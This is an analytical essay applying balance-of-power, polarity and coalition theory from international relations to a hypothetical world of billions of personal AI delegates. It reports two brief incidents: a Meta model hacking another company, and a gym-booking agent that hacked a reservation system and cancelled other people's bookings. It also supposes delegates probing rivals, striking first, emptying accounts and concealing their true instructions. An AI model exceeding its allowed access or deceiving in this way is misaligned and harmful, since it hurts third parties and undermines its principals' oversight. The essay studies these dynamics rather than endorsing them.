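# Balance of Power, Alliances and Chain-Ganging among Many AI Agents

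## Many AI agents with no common enforcer

Balance-of-power theory comes from international relations. Its central claim is that states with no government above them will ally or arm against any state that threatens to dominate the rest. Scholars have long disputed how well this works, and in particular whether war is less likely with two great powers or with many. They also study how alliances go wrong. Sometimes members leave the fighting to others, and sometimes one member starts a war and pulls its partners in, which is called chain-ganging.

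Several AI developers propose to give every person their own AI agent, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has named a balance of power as the foundation of safety in such a world. Billions of agents would then bargain, compete and form alliances on behalf of billions of people. If no authority could hold them to their agreements, their position would resemble that of states, and arguments about the balance of power among states might apply to them.

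### The proposal: an agent for every person

*The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists, describes AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of people, called their principals. A delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person and pursues that person's interests when dealing with other agents.

Some versions of the proposal don't go that far. In his first statement of it, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg promised everyone a superintelligence (an AI beyond human capacity) that would help them reach their goals, make things and be better friends. He contrasted this with a future in which all valuable work is automated under central direction and people live on "a dole of its output". He described the agent as an aid to its user and did not discuss what happens when two agents meet. OpenAI similarly aims to "give everyone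 on Earth a personal AGI", meaning an AI that can do most of the cognitive tasks humans can. NDTV attributes that plan to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist.

Other writers focus on how agents deal with one another. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity while he led a policy team at Google DeepMind, Krier imagines a "personal advocate" that knows its person's preferences and bargains over them all day. If a child on your street has asthma, your agent quotes passing diesel trucks a higher price, and a truck's agent works out whether to pay or take another route. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research funder ARIA, envisages agents as "faithful representatives" that negotiate for people and verify what others have agreed to. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) applies the idea to politics, describing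 a return to direct democracy in which each citizen has an AI agent as a political delegate.

Zuckerberg links AI agents to the balance of power in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of 10 August 2026. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is now. Similarly, a cybersecurity superintelligence would let a sole owner break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, all systems would be harder to break into. He applies the same reasoning to control of AI itself. He argues that safety comes from having "as many people and businesses as possible with different superintelligent agents" that check one another, and that the danger to avoid is a single AI that nothing else can check. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worries him more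 than any of the specific risks others talk about.

The lawyer example depends on a judge, whom the argument does not mention. Two superintelligent lawyers produce justice because a court hears them both and can enforce its ruling. Without a court, the example doesn't show much. The comparisons also set one holder against everybody, so they leave out the case in which some agents join forces against others.

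The agents would also be unequal. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want to pay for more computing power. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this inequality matters a great deal, because companies and governments will have agents too and can spend far more on running them. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company because its thinking also happens in human brains, but he expects his own cheap model would lose to a corporate one running at full expense. Even if every agent were equally able, a company's agents could work as one, while individuals' agents, each with a different person's goals, would struggle to coordinate. He still thinks individual agents are better than nothing, but concludes that people would also need something like a state committed to empowering its citizens.

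Zuckerberg also wants to keep the state, and wants the police and the military to have more computing power than those they police. He concedes that an AI able to improve itself might get a hundred times more intelligence out of each gigawatt, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's computers. Advocates of a world of AI delegates are therefore not asking for one without an enforcer, but they might get one if courts and police could not keep up.

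### Anarchy among delegates

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority can enforce agreements among the parties. It does not mean disorder, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them without a world government. Thompson (2025) argues in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* that people and AI would likewise live in statelessness without a third party to enforce the rules, and notes that economists have found cooperation surviving statelessness in a great variety of settings.

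Under anarchy, punishment is left to the victim. In Thompson's simple model, an AI can trade for something or steal it, and the victim can then punish the theft or let it pass. Punishing leaves the victim worse off by C, and letting the theft pass leaves it worse off by H. The threat to punish is believable only if C is smaller than H. Otherwise a sensible victim gives up, and a thief who can work that out steals. Courts and police spare victims most of this calculation, but an AI delegate without a court would have to make it every time.

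AI agents acting for people may lack a common enforcer because the other party is in another country, or because the deal is over in a second and worth only a few cents. A promise from another agent may also be worth little. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats such promises as "cheap talk", which is easy to produce and binds nobody. People can start and end agents at will, so an agent may not have a lasting reputation that gives it a reason to keep its word. Zuckerberg's plan for a private mode, in which even Meta cannot see what a user's agent handles, would protect users but might also make it harder for a court to find out what an agent had promised.

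Krier proposes reputation systems and automated escrow, in which a neutral party holds the money until both sides have done their part. That seems plausible for the truck and the clean-air fee. It is harder to see what a delegate could place in escrow to guarantee that it won't break into another's accounts next week, since the gains from doing so might exceed any deposit.

Delegates would also resemble states in being unable to fully observe each other's capabilities. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* explains why this matters, using a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys resources, so if both sides agree on each side's chances of winning, there is always a peaceful division that both would prefer. As an invented example, two delegates might dispute 100 hours of computing time, with each losing the equivalent of 10 hours if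 they fight. If both put their chances at 50%, each expects 40 hours from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40. If each rates its own chances at 70%, each expects 60, and no split of 100 hours can give 60 to both.

Goldstein writes about war between AI systems and humanity, and not all of his reasons for expecting such misjudgements clearly apply to delegates. Delegates, like humans, would find AI capabilities hard to measure. But he also expects humans and AIs to analyse the same information differently, whereas two delegates running on the same model might analyse it the same way. His other worry, a shift in power, seems to apply fully. An even split agreed today gives little assurance to a delegate whose rival will receive a much stronger model next month and can then demand new terms.

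Finally, a delegate might use force. It has no army, but it might be able to break into another delegate's systems, take over its computing power or empty its accounts. Episodes of this kind have already happened on a small scale. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, noted that a Meta model had hacked another company days before the essay came out. 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* mentions an Australian whose agent, asked to sign him up for gym classes, hacked the gym's reservation system and cancelled other people's bookings. The article gives this viral story only one sentence, so it may not have happened quite like that. As described, though, the agent used force on his behalf at other people's expense.

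### Two delegates: the security dilemma and preemption

Suppose Ana and Ben each run a small online business, with an AI agent managing the money and the rented servers. Ana's agent finds a weakness in its own defences, so it rents more computing power and probes systems like Ben's to learn what an attack from there would look like. Ben's agent detects the probing and the extra capacity, as it would if an attack were coming. Ana's agent can say it plans no attack, but a hostile agent would say the same. So Ben's agent also rents more capacity and starts probing. Within hours, Ana's agent has evidence of a threat that did not exist before its own probing began.

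International-relations scholars call this the security dilemma. The steps one party takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off, even if no one is greedy.

It can end in preemption, which means striking first because one believes an attack is imminent. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that peace is worth 100 to each side. A delegate that strikes first gets 70, since fighting is damaging and the other side hits back, while one that waits and is struck first gets 20. If *p* is the probability that the other side is about to strike, waiting is worth 100 − 80*p* on average, so striking first is better once *p* exceeds 30/80, or 37.5%.

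If attack is easier, so that the first striker keeps 90 and the victim 5, the threshold drops to 10/95, about 10.5%. With strong defences, where a striker ends up with 40 and a victim with 35, it rises to 60/65, about 92%. Peace is the best outcome for both delegates in all three versions, but when attack is easy, a one-in-nine suspicion that the other will strike is enough to start a fight. Suspicion also reinforces itself, because Ben's delegate can do the same calculation, and if it concludes that Ana's is close to the threshold, it has to raise its own estimate of *p*.

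The offence-defence balance is how easy attack is compared with defence, in fact or as the parties perceive it. Zuckerberg in effect forecasts that, in cybersecurity, this balance will favour defence once everyone has a capable agent. He points to open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people can find and fix its faults, and he expects the question to be settled when most of the world's code is verifiably secure. He may be right, but the balance could favour attack for a while before then. He seems to accept this, since he wants AI companies to help the government secure critical systems in the near term.

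### A third delegate

Suppose Chloe also has a delegate, and the three delegates have strengths of 5 (Ana's), 4 (Ben's) and 3 (Chloe's). As a simplification, assume that strengths add up when delegates fight side by side. Ana's delegate would beat Ben's one on one, but Chloe's, the weakest of the three, can now decide who wins by choosing a side. If it joins Ben's, they have 7 against 5, and if it joins Ana's, they have 8 against 4.

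Both of the others therefore have reason to court Chloe's delegate with money, data or promises of protection. It can also stand aside. If the other two fight and each loses 3, they finish at 2 and 1, which leaves Chloe's delegate the strongest at 3. Or Ben's delegate can drag it into a fight. If Ben's attacks Ana's and looks likely to lose, Chloe's may join a fight it would never have started, because it could otherwise face Ana's alone, 3 against about 5.

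These options don't exist with only two delegates, and they also change what a delegate needs to know. Ana's delegate could measure Ben's servers perfectly and still not know whether it faced a strength of 4 or 7, because that depends on what Chloe's delegate does.

The usual terms for this are as follows. A coalition is any group of agents that acts together for a time, with or without a pact. An alliance is an agreement or settled expectation that the parties will help one another in a conflict, so it can exist for years before anybody acts on it. Balancing means joining forces, or building up one's own, against whoever threatens to dominate: Chloe's delegate balances if it sides with Ben's because Ana's is the strongest. (It might equally side with Ana's and share the winnings.)

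Krier welcomes coalitions of delegates. He imagines that when a factory proposes to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents form a bargaining group "in a nanosecond" and name a collective price. But the same agents could combine just as quickly against one resident, and the factory could try to buy some of them off.

### How delegates differ from states

- States number about two hundred; delegates could number billions, and thirty of them already allow more than a billion possible coalitions.
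- Delegates could negotiate, change sides and attack in seconds, where states usually need days or months.
- A person can copy a delegate or delete it, so neither its strength nor its reputation is as fixed as a state's.
- Many delegates may descend from a few common models, as Krier expects, and could share the same habits and the same flaws.
- One delegate might be able to read another's code before trusting it, which no government can do with another government.
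- Each delegate has a human principal, who may be able to correct it, replace it or answer for it in court.

Goldstein also contrasts AI systems with states, which can sometimes agree on limits in war, such as sparing cities or keeping the fighting within a border, because each side has cities and borders and can see that the other does. An AI system may have neither, in which case a fight would lack these obvious limits. Delegates do have people behind them on both sides, with bank accounts and businesses to lose, and a rule about leaving those alone might limit a fight in a similar way.

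Of these differences, speed probably makes preemption more tempting, but readable code might remove much of the suspicion that drives it. The idea that delegates would behave like states is therefore a hypothesis. Formal models can test it if their assumptions aren't specific to states. Past wars provide evidence only by analogy, and experiments with today's AI agents provide direct evidence, but on a small scale.

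## Whether two powers or many make war less likely

Polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. In the 1960s, during the Cold War, political scientists began to argue over whether a bipolar world led by the United States and the Soviet Union was safer than the multipolar Europe in which both world wars had started. Most of their reasons concern how many rivals a party can watch and whether it can tell who will help whom, rather than armies or territory, so they might also apply to AI delegates.

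### Waltz's case for two powers

Kenneth Waltz made the best-known case for bipolarity. He founded the neorealist school, which explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. He defended the Cold War arrangement in *The Stability of a Bipolar World* (1964) and built the argument into his general theory of 1979.

The argument for two powers starts from the claim that each is so much stronger than its allies that it can look after itself, mostly by building up its own arms. Suppose two powers have a strength of 45 each, and ten small states have a strength of 1 each, with five on either side. If one small state changes sides, the balance moves from 50–50 to 49–51, which hardly matters. If there are instead six equal powers, three against three, and one changes sides, the balance moves from 50–50 to 33–67, which could decide a war. A great power that needs its allies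 this badly has to put up with what they do. One that doesn't can discipline them, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956, and no ally can drag it into a war by getting into trouble.

Bipolarity also makes it clear who has to act. If the Soviet Union gained ground, only the United States was strong enough to respond, and everyone knew it. Among five powers, each can hope that one of the other four will respond.

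Finally, Waltz thought that two powers were less likely to misjudge each other because each has only one serious rival to study. With more powers, a government must estimate the strength of every rival and also guess which side each will take. A mistake about either can lead to a war that nobody would have started with better information. Ana's delegate faced this problem once Chloe's could join in.

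Waltz's defence of the Cold War also relied on a factor unrelated to the number of powers. Both superpowers had second-strike capability, meaning that each could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. He later gave this more weight. The Stimson Center's *Assumption Testing* (2023), an American think tank's review of the polarity debate, quotes a 1993 article in which Waltz wrote that a multipolar world loses the simplicity of a bipolar one but that nuclear weapons largely restore it. If that is right, the Cold War was safe because each side could see how much damage a war would do, and having only two powers was one of several ways of making that clear.

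### Deutsch and Singer's case for many

Deutsch and Singer (1964) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. They expected wars to become rarer and less intense as a system moves from bipolarity towards multipolarity.

They defined a stable system as one that will probably keep its essential features: no single nation comes to dominate, most members survive, and large-scale war doesn't break out. For a single nation, stability means staying independent without much risk of having to fight for survival. One kind of stability can exist without the other, as the numbers below show.

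Their argument begins by counting relationships. *N* powers form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship, five have ten, and eight have 28. More relationships mean more chances to trade, bargain and find partners, but also more chances to quarrel, so the count alone doesn't settle whether two powers or many make war less likely.

One argument that having more powers makes war less likely is that governments have limited attention. Among *N* powers, a government that divides its attention equally gives each rival a share of 1/(*N* − 1), which is all of it with two powers, a quarter with five and a seventh with eight. Deutsch and Singer assumed that a nation must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before moving towards armed conflict with it. Once there are enough powers, no rival gets that much. Arms races would slow down for the same reason, since each side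 has to notice and answer what the other is building.

The third element, which other scholars took up most, is that ties cut across one another. In a multipolar world, a country's opponent over a border may be its partner in trade or its ally against someone else, so both would lose by treating each other purely as enemies. In a bipolar world, every quarrel sets the same two sides against each other and adds to the hostility left by the last.

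Waltz thus agreed with Deutsch and Singer that each power gets less attention when there are more of them, but he feared that distracted governments would misjudge their rivals, while Deutsch and Singer hoped they would be too distracted to fight. The table shows how much the hopeful view has to assume. It sets the risk of war in a two-power world at 1 and supposes that the risk within any pair depends on the share of attention its members give each other. It gives the total risk across all pairs if the risk within each pair falls in proportion to that share, and if it falls with the square of the share. The numbers are only illustrative.

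| Powers | Pairs | Attention per rival | Total risk, proportional | Total risk, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 28 | 14% | 4 | 0.57 |

In the proportional case, the number of pairs grows faster than the risk in each pair falls, so there are more wars overall. Each power's risk stays the same, because it has more rivals but each is less dangerous. The system becomes safer only if halving the attention in a pair cuts its risk to about a quarter or less. Deutsch and Singer assumed an extreme version of this, with a minimum level of attention below which the risk is zero.

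The assumption of equal division is also weak, because nothing forces a government to spread its attention evenly. France and Germany were preoccupied with each other for much of the period from 1871 to 1914, although Europe had several other great powers.

Deutsch and Singer also conceded that, on their own model, even multipolar systems that play by balance-of-power rules destroy themselves in the long run. Wars sometimes eliminate a member and new members seldom appear, so the number drifts down. In Italy, for example, the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 in 1300 to 10 by 1527. Deutsch and Singer still thought tight bipolar systems much more unstable over any period. They hoped that a move towards multipolarity, if governments could slow the spread of nuclear weapons, would allow time to find a more dependable basis for order. Unlike city states, delegates need not dwindle in number,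 because anybody can start a new one, although the share of power held by the largest could still grow.

### What the historical tests found

Michael Haas noted in *International Subsystems* that these hypotheses were still largely untested by 1970. He tested them and concluded that bipolarity brings fewer but longer wars. This doesn't help either side much, because fewer wars could be better or worse than the alternative, depending on how long they last.

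Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War* (1984), argued that much of the disagreement came from using "bipolarity" to mean two things. He distinguished power bipolarity, in which two hostile powers are so far ahead of the rest that they can defend themselves without help, from cluster bipolarity, in which most states have joined one of two hostile camps. A system can have either without the other. In the Second World War nearly every important state belonged to one of two camps, but Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union depended on one another, so power was multipolar. By the early 1970s Europe still had two dominant powers, but the camps around them had loosened.

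Wayman expected power bipolarity and cluster bipolarity to have opposite effects. Under power bipolarity, a great power can leave a reckless ally isolated until it backs down, so the wars that do break out should stay small. Cluster bipolarity should make war more likely because it removes the states in the middle, which offer neutral ground and carry proposals that neither camp would accept from the other. France played this role in 1968 when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam. On this reading, Waltz was right about power, and Deutsch and Singer were right about alliances.

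He tested this on the major powers from 1815 to 1965, of which there were between four and eight at any time, and he fixed his hypotheses before looking at any data. About every five years he measured the share of the major powers' combined capability held by the top two, then counted the nation-months of war (one nation at war for one month) over the next five years. To measure alliances, he treated any group whose members all had defence pacts with one another as a single bloc, and divided the number of blocs and unattached powers by the number of major powers. If three of five powers form a bloc, for example, the bloc and the two unattached powers make three units, so the index is 3/5, or 0.6. A low value means that the powers are grouped into few blocs.

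The two kinds of polarity were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01 over the whole period, so sorting historical periods simply into bipolar and multipolar mixes the two kinds up.

- Power was multipolar, meaning that the top two held half or less of the total, in 34% of the years. Those years saw 27% of the wars between states that involved a major power, slightly fewer than chance would give.
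- Three-quarters of the wars that broke out in multipolar years were large, including both world wars. Three-quarters of those in bipolar years were small.

This is the opposite of Haas's finding, since the bipolar years had slightly more wars, but smaller ones. Wayman suspects that Haas and others classified periods by impression, without saying whether they meant power or alliances. But his own correlation shrinks when he draws the line between bipolar and multipolar somewhere other than at 50%.

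In the twentieth century, war decreased when the major powers' alliances became more scattered, with a correlation of −0.56 between the changes in the two, whereas in the nineteenth century blocs tended to break up before wars. Wayman guesses that rising hostility in the nineteenth century both led to war and made states leave their blocs to keep their options open, so the loosening of alliances only appeared to cause war. He had no measure of hostility to test this. Even the twentieth-century correlation explains only about 31% of the variation in war (0.56 squared), and because war and alliances affect each other, he treats his correlations as suggestive only.

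The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita had found a contrary result, with more war in the twentieth century when states formed more separate clusters. War had a correlation of 0.32 with the number of possible pairings between clusters and 0.52 with an increase in that number. But he counted all states, large and small. In 1960 his method found a cluster consisting of Finland and Mongolia. Adding this pair to the ten other clusters raised the number of possible pairings from 45 to 55, as much as adding NATO did. By his measure the 1950s were one of the four most multipolar decades since the Napoleonic Wars, while by Wayman's they were the most bipolar. Counting every actor equally can badly misrepresent which ones matter, and the distortion would be greater with billions of delegates.

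Hopf (1991), in *Polarity, the Offense-Defense Balance, and War*, pointed out that Waltz's evidence came down to the multipolar systems before the two world wars and the bipolar Cold War. He tested Waltz's claim that bipolar systems are more peaceful on Europe between 1495 and 1559, which changed from a multipolar to a bipolar system around 1521 while the way wars were fought stayed much the same. He found about as much war after the change as before it. He concluded that polarity couldn't explain the level of war, and that the offence-defence balance, which hadn't changed either, explained it better.

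The test is clever, but it shows less about the offence-defence balance than about polarity. A constant balance is consistent with a steady level of war, but so is any other factor that stayed constant. The balance is also hard to measure, as *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes in discussing the political scientist Stephen Van Evera's attempt to relate it to the wars of Europe after 1815 and of ancient China. In *Polarity and International Stability* (1993), an exchange between Manus Midlarsky and Hopf, Midlarsky offered another explanation of the sixteenth-century result, which is that the effect of polarity depends on the scarcity of the resources states want. Hopf replied that the idea needed more work but might fit with his own.

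### Why so few cases settle so little

The Stimson Center notes that multipolarity has been by far the most common arrangement in history, which leaves few other systems to compare it with. Scholars also disagree on how to classify some systems. Three analyses variously classify the world of 1919 as unipolar, balanced multipolar, and unbalanced multipolar.

Waltz relied on a pattern of three periods, with great-power war ending both multipolar ones but not the bipolar one. If polarity had no effect and each period had the same independent chance of ending in such a war, this pattern would occur by luck about one time in eight if that chance were a half, and at most about one time in seven, if it were two-thirds. The pattern is therefore weak support for his theory, especially since he formed the theory after seeing it. The single peaceful case is also the only one in which both sides had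 nuclear weapons, so nobody can tell from it whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the peace.

Dale Copeland, a critic of Waltz, objected that the belief in bipolar stability rests on the Cold War alone. He also thinks that a great power in a multipolar world should be warier of starting a war it might lose. In a hypothetical example, a power of strength 5 that faces only a power of strength 4 has a reasonable chance of winning and then ruling unopposed. If there are also two powers of strength 3, and it loses 3 in the war with its first rival, it is left with strength 2 against two fresh opponents with a combined strength of 6, so it would do better not to start the war. But this argument is about deliberate attack, and Waltz mainly feared miscalculation. A multipolar world could have fewer deliberate attacks but more wars caused by miscalculation.

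The Stimson Center concludes that multipolarity probably brings more small wars and fewer wars between great powers. This conflicts with Wayman's data, in which multipolar years had slightly fewer but larger wars. The two differ partly because the Stimson Center includes civil wars, which Wayman leaves out. The political scientist Joseph Grieco sees little reason, in logic or in the record, to think that polarity affects the chances of war at all. The evidence doesn't quite require that conclusion, because Wayman's result about the size of wars is at least consistent with Waltz's mechanism. But the evidence does suggest that any effect of the number of powers is smaller than that of other factors, such as nuclear weapons or hostility, which is a reason to trust the mechanisms more than the averages when reasoning from states to AI.

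### The case for a single power

Some scholars think that war is least likely when there is a single dominant power. William Wohlforth has argued that a unipolar world is stable, and he and Stephen Brooks have argued that the world is still partly unipolar because no rival matches the United States' global military reach or its network of allies. On this view, when one state is far stronger than the rest, nobody disagrees about who would win a war with it, which largely removes the misjudgement that leads to war in the bargaining model described earlier. Weaker states have little to gain from challenging the leading state, which can also stop quarrels among them before they grow.

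Wars can still happen when one state is dominant. Nuno Monteiro, who wrote a book on unipolar politics, expects the dominant state to fight minor powers that refuse to accept its position, and the American campaigns in the Balkans and the Middle East fit that expectation. Over the past thirty years or so, wars between states have become much rarer and civil wars more common.

The unipolar position applies naturally to AI. States live in anarchy because no government enforces their agreements, but a single dominant AI could enforce agreements among delegates. This arrangement would offer no protection from the dominant AI itself, which is the danger Zuckerberg warns of. Advocates of a balance among delegates may still want some unipolarity. Zuckerberg's better-equipped police, for instance, are supposed to make the state stronger than any coalition it is likely to face, and the delegates would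 balance one another under the state's authority.

### Counting the powers among billions of delegates

Whether any of this applies to a world of delegates depends first on how many powers it would have, and the number of delegates is a poor guide to that. People who write about AI futures sometimes distinguish an AI oligopoly, in which a handful of AI systems compete in a rough balance much like the great powers of Europe, from a fully diluted population, in which there are so many systems that none matters much alone. The useful tools for studying a diluted population are those economists use for markets and biologists use for evolution. Most real arrangements would lie between the two.

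The effective number of powers measures how concentrated power is. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each power's share. If five powers hold 20% each, the sum is 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 and the effective number is 5. If one of them holds nearly everything, the number is close to 1. Economists use the same sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is.

This calculation and those that follow are illustrations. Suppose that all the world's delegates run on four AI models, which hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the power, and that delegates on the same model always act together. The squares of these shares add up to 0.30, so the effective number is 1/0.30, or about 3.3. Billions of agents then behave like three or four great powers, which is close to the situation Waltz worried about. If every delegate acts on its own, the effective number is in the billions.

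Between these extremes, the effective number rises quickly as fewer delegates act together. Suppose a fraction *f* of the delegates on each model act together and the rest act independently. Each bloc's share is then multiplied by *f* and its square by *f*², while the independent delegates are too small to add anything to the sum of squares. The effective number becomes 3.3/*f*², which is about 13 if half the delegates on each model act together and about 330 if a tenth do. So a diluted world requires most delegates, though not all, to act independently of the others on their model.

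Delegates on the same model can act together without agreeing to. Their goals differ because they work for different people, and two of them may represent opposite sides of the same dispute. But a developer can change the behaviour of all of them with one update, and an attack that fools one will probably fool the rest. They may act together only rarely, for example in an emergency, so the same population could be diluted most of the time and an oligopoly at a critical moment.

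The effective number of powers can hide a dominant one. Suppose one model holds half of all power and its delegates act as one, while billions of independent delegates share the other half. The sum of squares is 0.25, so the effective number is 4, but this world has one major power and a crowd of tiny ones. The Stimson Center describes numerical rules that some studies use, under which a system is unipolar if one state holds half of the power resources, bipolar if two together hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more. By those rules this world is unipolar, and the world of the four models, where the top two hold 70%, is bipolar. The effective number measures how finely power is divided, and the largest share shows whether anyone can dominate, so one needs to look at both.

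Wayman's distinction also applies to delegates, with each model's share corresponding to power and the pattern of deals among delegates corresponding to clusters. A delegate on one model can have its closest partners on another. Wayman thought the best combination for the nuclear age was two dominant powers with alliances that cross between their camps. For delegates, the counterpart would be a few strong models whose users constantly trade with users of the other models. This could go wrong if developers give their own delegates reasons to deal mainly with each other, much as shops use loyalty cards to keep customers coming back.

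### When attention is cheap

Deutsch and Singer's case depends on attention being scarce. A foreign ministry has a limited number of experts and a head of government has limited time, but a delegate can run copies of itself. If monitoring another delegate takes one second of computing a day, monitoring a thousand takes about 17 minutes, which a personal delegate could do in the background. Only monitoring everyone would be out of reach, since a billion delegates would require about 11,600 computers running continuously.

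So the restraint that Deutsch and Singer relied on would mostly fail among delegates that deal with one another, because an attacker would not fall short of the minimum share of attention needed. Worse, an attacker could give full attention to a thousand victims at once, which no state has ever been able to do. Attack could scale with computing power, and the rich could buy more of it. Defence could scale too, if people's delegates watched the same thousand neighbours for signs of trouble and warned each other. The argument would then depend on whether attack or defence gains more from an extra hour of computing, which Deutsch and Singer did not have to consider.

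Human attention is still scarce. A delegate's principal can approve only a handful of serious decisions a day, so if delegates must ask before starting a conflict, their principals' limited attention restrains them in the way Deutsch and Singer expected limited attention to restrain governments. That restraint would last only as long as the rule did, and a delegate that has to wait for its principal is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't, for the reasons given earlier about preemption.

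Their other argument, that ties cut across one another, looks stronger at this scale. A delegate might haggle with a neighbour's delegate over a fence, buy electricity from it, and oppose it in an insurance claim, all in one day. With that many dealings, hardly anybody is purely an enemy. But ties restrain a party only if it would lose something by breaking them. Countries find it slow and expensive to replace a trading partner, which helps keep the peace. A delegate that can find another electricity seller in a second loses little by quarrelling with this one. Wayman also warned that cross-cutting ties can be exploited, since a party that feels threatened on one issue has a motive to stir up trouble on another and split its opponents. He gave the example of the Soviet Union, which won friends among militant Arab states wary of communism by arming them against Israel. An AI system that knows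 what divides each pair of its opponents could do that more easily and more often.

### Whether uncertainty grows with the number of agents

Waltz worried that more powers make the world harder to predict. This might be less true among delegates if they can inspect each other, or if there are so many of them that their differences average out.

Support in a dispute is easier to predict when many delegates decide independently, because their individual choices average out. Suppose that Ana's delegate is in a dispute, and that each of the other delegates is equally likely to side with it or against it. With four other delegates of equal strength, it can expect two supporters, give or take one, which is a wide range if the outcome depends on their support. With 10,000 deciding independently, it can expect 5,000, give or take about 50, so the uncertainty falls from 50% of the expected support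 to 1%. But if all 10,000 run on one model and decide alike, they will all side with it or all side against it, and Ana's delegate can predict their support no better than if there were only one of them.

Under the same coin-flip assumption, the typical error in predicting what share of the onlookers' total strength will take one's side is 1/(2√*n*), where *n* is the effective number of powers. For the four models, √*n* is 1.83, so the error is about 27 percentage points. For the population where a tenth of the delegates on each model act together, it is under 3 percentage points.

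This picture is more complicated than Waltz's or Deutsch and Singer's. With only two powers, there are no third parties to predict. Adding a third and a fourth creates a great deal of uncertainty, as Waltz said, but the uncertainty falls again as more independent parties join, and it might almost vanish when power is spread thinly among very many of them. The dangerous range is the middle, where there are a few large blocs and nobody knows which side each will take. Three or four AI models with loyal users would fall in that range. However, onlookers seldom decide independently. They watch each other and tend to join whoever seems to be winning, so a small signal can swing even a large population to one side.

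Inspection could reduce the uncertainty further. A delegate that can read another's code and instructions can learn how strong the other is and how it would react to a threat, which is much of what governments use spies to find out. If the delegates run on only four models, one that has studied all four already knows a lot about everyone. Inspection would have roughly the effect that Waltz attributed to nuclear weapons in a multipolar world, making the consequences of a fight clear however many parties there are.

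It wouldn't remove all uncertainty. People's delegates differ in their private instructions, which a principal may have good reasons not to show, and a delegate might show one set and follow another. Principals can also change their minds or suddenly switch to a new model. One delegate's rule may also depend on another's. Chloe's delegate may have the simple rule "help whoever is attacked". But if its rule is "help Ben's delegate unless Dan's helps Ana's", Ana's delegate has to read Dan's too, and Dan's may depend on someone else's. With *k* onlookers, each of whom can take one side, take the other or stay out, there are 3^*k* possible line-ups. That is 27 for three onlookers and 59,049 for ten. A delegate with plenty of computing power could work through all 59,049 quickly, but for fifty onlookers the number has 24 digits, and the delegate would have to guess.

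## Which coalitions hold together when no promise can be enforced

A delegate facing fifty onlookers cannot consider every possible coalition, but it may not need to, because many would break up soon after winning. Nothing would stop the members from turning on one another, so those who expect to be the next target have a reason not to join. Formal models use this logic to identify which coalitions would hold.

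In the 1980s, political scientists built a group of models to express balance-of-power theory mathematically. Economists later built another group to explain purges in dictatorships. Both groups of models assume that whoever has more than half of all power can defeat the rest, and that no promise is binding after the fight, but they lead to different conclusions about who survives.

### Buying safety by making a rival stronger

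*The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (Wagner, 1986) and *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1986) study agents that each hold some amount of a resource, which they both want and use to fight. Any coalition with more than half of the total can absorb everyone else.

Niou and Ordeshook distinguished two kinds of stability. A system has system stability if no agent's existence is under threat. It also has resource stability if no agent's resources are under threat. They assumed that leaders want more resources but put survival first, and that leaders consider the situation any attack or alliance would leave them in before joining it.

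Suppose Ana's delegate has 120 units, Ben's has 100 and Chloe's has 80. None has more than 150, which is half the total, so none can win alone, but any two can beat the third. If Ana's and Chloe's delegates threaten Ben's, they have 200 units against 100, and Ben's looks certain to lose.

Ben's delegate can save itself by giving 30 units to Ana's, which leaves Ana's with 150, Ben's with 70 and Chloe's with 80. Ben's and Chloe's delegates together now have exactly half the units, so they can't defeat Ana's, and Ana's can't defeat the two of them. Ana's could still beat Ben's with Chloe's help, but it would want to gain units by doing so, and any gain would take it past half. It could then absorb Chloe's delegate too. Chloe's delegate foresees this and refuses to help, so no delegate has a profitable move left.

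The original split therefore had system stability but not resource stability, and the new one has both. Ben's delegate gives units to Ana's rather than Chloe's because bringing Chloe's up to 150 would take 70 units instead of 30. With three agents, the victim always keeps *R*/2 minus the holdings of the attacker that received nothing, here 150 − 80 = 70. This is positive whenever every agent starts with less than *R*/2.

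Wagner's game doesn't allow such payments. The victim resists one of its two attackers while the other takes its resources unopposed. If the unopposed attacker gets too close to *R*/2, the other attacker is also in danger and would rather join the victim, so the victim survives with part of its resources. Robert Powell and Emerson Niou each pointed out to Wagner that the victim would prefer to hand over just enough to bring the unopposed attacker to *R*/2, if it could, because it would lose less. The payment of 30 units in the example does this.

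Wagner accepted the point, but only if the other attacker has no chance to respond. If Ana's delegate tried to accept the 30 units and Chloe's could make a counter-offer before they changed hands, Chloe's and Ben's would both prefer to join against Ana's. Delegates could transfer money or computing power in a second, which seems to make the payment more likely to work, but Chloe's might be able to reply just as fast.

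### Wagner's results for two to five agents

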